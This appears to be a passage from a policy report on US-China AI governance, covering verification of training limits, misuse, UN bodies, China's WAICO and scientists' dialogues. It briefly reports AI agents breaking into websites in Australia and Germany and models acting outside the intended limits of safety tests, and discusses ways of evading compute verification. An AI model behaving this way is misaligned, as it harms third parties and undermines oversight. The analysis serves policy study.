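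A run with 290,000 chips would involve many people, any of whom might report it. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese engineer would probably need asylum more than the money, but Beijing would regard the offer as an invitation to defect. The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance that reporting a violation to the inspectors was legal.

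### What would weaken a limit

The most predictable problem is that training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 290,000 chips today would need about 10,700 in three years, which is close to the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors in the sampling example would then have to examine about 580 chips instead of 20 for the same chance of success. To keep models below the same level of ability, governments would have to lower the limit on training every year.

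A country could also spread a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with around 5,000 chips. Supplying 290,000 chips would take 58 such sites, each drawing only about five megawatts. But the sites would have to exchange a lot of data, and more people would know about the project.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for example by training it further on hard problems or giving it more time to work on each answer. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for later training, which 29 H100s could reach in 100 days.

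Research into better methods is harder still to police. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He lists 28 ways to check a ban on such research, including AI programs that read a company's code and report only violations. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them. But interviews become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a company can copy a program and nobody can interview it in the same way.

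Finally, a government could obey every limit on training and still secretly use a model it already had to attack foreign networks or design better AI. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), concentrate on unauthorised development and leave unauthorised use to future work. Baker and colleagues also leave most small-scale use outside their study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once using a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would need to control use as well as training, with more invasive checks. They wanted a halt before that point. The hacking tests of December 2026 and the reports about unreleased models suggest that it may be close.

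### Misuse and the lessons of arms control

Criminals and terrorists don't need to train their own models, because cheap access to a finished one is enough. A worldwide ban on large training runs would leave every copy of ARTEX working, along with the open-weight models that drive it. The ban could stop stronger models from appearing, which would be a benefit if the next generation were the first to make engineered pandemics easy. But governments would still need ordinary policing, better computer security and controls on biological materials to deal with the models already in circulation.

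O'Hanlon expects AI and microbiology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because they are easier to hide, and points to the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators have never managed to create a verification system for it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, partly in institutes that appeared to do civilian research.

His comparison fits the use of AI better than its development. A gang with a downloaded model is at least as hard to find as a small biological laboratory, but a training run that draws 290 megawatts has a footprint visible to satellites. For the next few years, limits on the very largest training runs could therefore resemble nuclear arms control, with declarations, counts and inspectors. O'Hanlon also sees some hope for the harder cases. He finds promise in "societal verification" of what leading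 scientists are doing, which would rely partly on colleagues who notice something wrong and are willing to report it.

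## Cooperation that includes other countries

Criminals can use models from any country, and AI agents can break into computers anywhere, but an agreement between the United States and China would bind only those two governments. In the collection that Chan opens, Zheng Lefeng therefore calls their cooperation necessary "but far from sufficient". Zheng thinks its value may depend mainly on whether it leads to a wider system.

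Suppose, with invented dates, that a dangerous ability appears in an American model today, in a Chinese model in six months and in another country's model in two years. If only American developers restrict it, criminals get it in six months, but if Chinese developers restrict it too, criminals have to wait two years. A treaty among all countries that took five years to negotiate would come three years too late. A deal between the US and China is worth having, but it stops protecting anyone after two years unless other countries have joined by then. Countries other than the US and China hold less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power, but that may still be enough for a developer in one of them to match today's best models eventually, especially as training gets cheaper.

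AI accidents already involve countries other than the US and China. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into websites in Australia and Germany, neither of which is part of the US-China incident channel. The next accident could also start in China. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists the Chinese model Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini among the models that have acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

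### The nuclear comparison

Zheng proposes modeling this cooperation on the system that has kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists. The system's main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was aimed at states, but decades of practice also made the weapons very hard for anyone else to get. Of the three supports Zheng credits, only physical control has no real equivalent for a finished AI model, which anyone can copy.

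Each government has some legal responsibility for what happens with AI on its territory. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every country to have laws that stop non-state actors from making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This would cover a terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen, but the resolution does not mention the developer whose model helped. The remaining support, a consensus that such terrorism is unacceptable, would achieve little without the other two.

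Zheng proposes three stages:

1. The two governments resume talks, with a focus on non-state actors.
2. They agree on red lines and promote them in regional and global forums.
3. They work through the UN to spell out each state's duty to prevent misuse, and connect AI to existing work against terrorism.

Zheng would restrict only the most catastrophic uses of AI and would not try to deny countries the technology itself. By December 2026 the first stage had begun, with a broader agenda than Zheng suggested, but there were no red lines to promote.

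The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this order. It shows that two rivals can write a treaty quickly, but that other countries will want something in return for joining. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons demanded changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and the treaty was ready for signature less than a year later. But India has never signed it and calls it discriminatory, and France and China did not join until 1992.

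### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel, has 40 members who serve for three years, including two Americans and two Chinese. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel's first report found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That may protect the panel's reputation, but it leaves governments to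 work out what to do.

They are supposed to do so in the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, was open to all 193 UN member states. The United States sent a White House senior adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In a later discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought the session had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that. The law professor Magliveras (2026) notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a binding AI treaty.

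The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. On September 23, 2026, France's foreign minister chaired a Council briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems. Britain convened the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

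Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to share newly found weaknesses. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to verify those agreements.

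The governments were further apart. France wanted states to write common rules at the UN. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. The Russian representative wanted humans to keep control of AI but thought each state should decide on its own controls, so Russia was closer to the United States than to France on national sovereignty. The meeting was a briefing for exchanging views and imposed no obligations.

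The link to counterterrorism that Zheng wants is beginning to form. On September 11 the Security Council met to mark 25 years since the attacks on the United States, with militants' growing use of AI on the agenda. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members were set to adopt their first statement on terrorism in five years. The talks beforehand were reportedly tense and touched on the statement's wording about new technology.

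### Who has signed what

The table shows how the two governments have responded to the main international efforts on AI.

| Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Founding member | Not a member |
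| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| APEC AI Initiative, 2025 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Not a member | Founder |

Both governments have signed texts that commit them to little. The Bletchley Declaration named catastrophic risks but committed countries mainly to studying them and continuing talks. The Seoul statement was more specific and supported thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. By the Paris meeting, the organisers had shifted their attention from catastrophic risks to investment and access. Britain, which had started the series of meetings, also declined to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text did not deal adequately with national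 security.

The United States and China both supported the New Delhi declaration, along with more than 80 other countries, but its commitments are voluntary. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios told the summit the day before the declaration was released that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Washington can evidently accept a voluntary declaration while rejecting an international authority.

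The safety institutes do more practical work. The founding members of their network were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested the same models together, partly to see whether testers in different countries and languages get the same results. Small differences in method can change a model's score, so this work would have to come before any common safety standard. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

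China's absence from the network is a serious gap because members cannot agree on testing methods with the country that makes most of the best open-weight models. The China AI Safety and Development Association could be a counterpart, but some members would worry about teaching Chinese laboratories how to draw out dangerous abilities from models. China could join the work on statistics and reporting without seeing the most sensitive tests.

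### China's new organisation

On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Foreign Ministry said in November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

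Magliveras explains that WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training officials and engineers, and aligning technical standards. A council of all members will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote. Companies and individuals may contribute money if the council approves. One of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI risks together, but the functions Magliveras lists don't include inspections or incident reports.

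SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's 37 members as of August. They include Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but no EU country. China is the only member with leading frontier developers, so common rules within WAICO would do little to prevent safety arbitrage unless they also bound Chinese companies.

Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw WAICO as more of a show than a source of clear commitments. SESEC's list contradicts their claim that few African countries had taken part, since ten of the original 29 signatories are African. Those governments presumably see a use for it. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for developing countries at the launch.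 SESEC says it is unclear whether members will adopt Chinese standards.

Some countries are hedging. Kazakhstan was a founding signatory of WAICO three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative.

### APEC and the G20

APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, can only issue voluntary commitments. The AI Initiative its leaders adopted in South Korea in 2025 is mostly about growth, skills and infrastructure. In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump told the leaders he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2026* (2026) lists eight subjects covered by the leaders' joint document, including the digital economy and emerging technologies,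 but has no heading for safety.

The G20 brings together most of the world's largest economies. Its 2019 principles call for AI to be robust, secure and safe, but there is no means of enforcing them. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and is hosting this December's summit in Miami. Trump said he would not invite South Africa, which would leave out one of Africa's main voices on AI.

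APEC has one advantage over the UN and the G20 in that Taiwan takes part, under the name Chinese Taipei. Any system for tracking chips would need records from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty.

### Unofficial channels

Scientists have agreed on far more than their governments have. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from China and the West, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers.

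In Venice that September, the group asked states to prepare for AI emergencies together and to fund research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them. These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific wording. But the signatories had chosen to attend a meeting about safety, so they are not a fair sample of scientists in either country, let alone of officials.

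The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is closer to government, since former officials take part. Its joint products include a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, which is modest but would be useful to anyone drafting an incident report. The participants signed their 2026 essays individually, which let Zheng say openly that Chan's proposals were not enough.

### What the governments want

Washington's case against global rules is partly practical. Kratsios argues that bureaucracy and centralised control would keep people from benefiting from AI. A UN system would also give a vote to governments that censor their citizens, and it would burden American companies most, since they build most of the best models. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios instead urged countries to build their own national AI on American technology.

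The American position leaves some room for joint work. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw potential benefits in coordinating with partners on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Coordination could include warnings about incidents. The American offer of national AI has been less convincing since Washington cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories of Pax Silica now want reassurance that they won't be cut off.

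Beijing wants the UN at the centre of cooperation on AI and says that richer countries should help poorer ones use the technology. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in 2024 that AI was not a cake for a small group of people, Zhang reports in *China's envoy* (2024). China and Zambia lead a group at the UN on training and other help for developing countries. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) describes the group's meeting in May. This policy wins China votes and customers, but it also meets a real demand. However, China's own new organisation is outside the UN system.

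Other governments have reason to fear rules written by the United States and China alone. Those rules might deny them useful models, as a ban on powerful open-weight models would, or protect the companies that are already ahead. Before the Geneva session, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Qi Haotian argues that safety measures should not make it harder for latecomers to develop. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

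The fear grew after Trump, Xi and Putin issued their joint statement in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman was asked whether such a "G3" would weaken international organisations (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, 2026). He replied that China considers all countries equal, but did not say whether the three would meet again.

### Two countries or many?

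Two governments can move faster than the UN. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel four months after Trump's visit to Beijing, while the UN took almost 22 months between deciding in 2024 to hold a Global Dialogue and opening the first session. But the two countries still have not agreed on what counts as an incident, so they have moved quickly mainly in announcing the channel.

The number of countries needed depends on the task. Common safeguards for models have to cover only the countries with capable developers, perhaps ten in the next few years. Limits on training would also need the cooperation of places that make chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Warnings about runaway agents should reach any country whose computers are at risk. Washington and Beijing could make it easier to include other countries by choosing a definition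 of an incident that others can adopt, and by promising to warn third countries as quickly as they warn each other.

The Security Council offers a faster way to restrict the gravest kinds of misuse. If the United States and China agreed on a narrow rule, such as a duty to stop developers from releasing models that can help people make pandemic viruses, the Council could bind all 193 UN members to it, as it did with Resolution 1540 in 2004. That would take nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Several countries objected in 2004 to the Council making laws for everyone, and they would probably do so again. They might object less if the resolution came with help for their own defences, which many of them want more than new rules.
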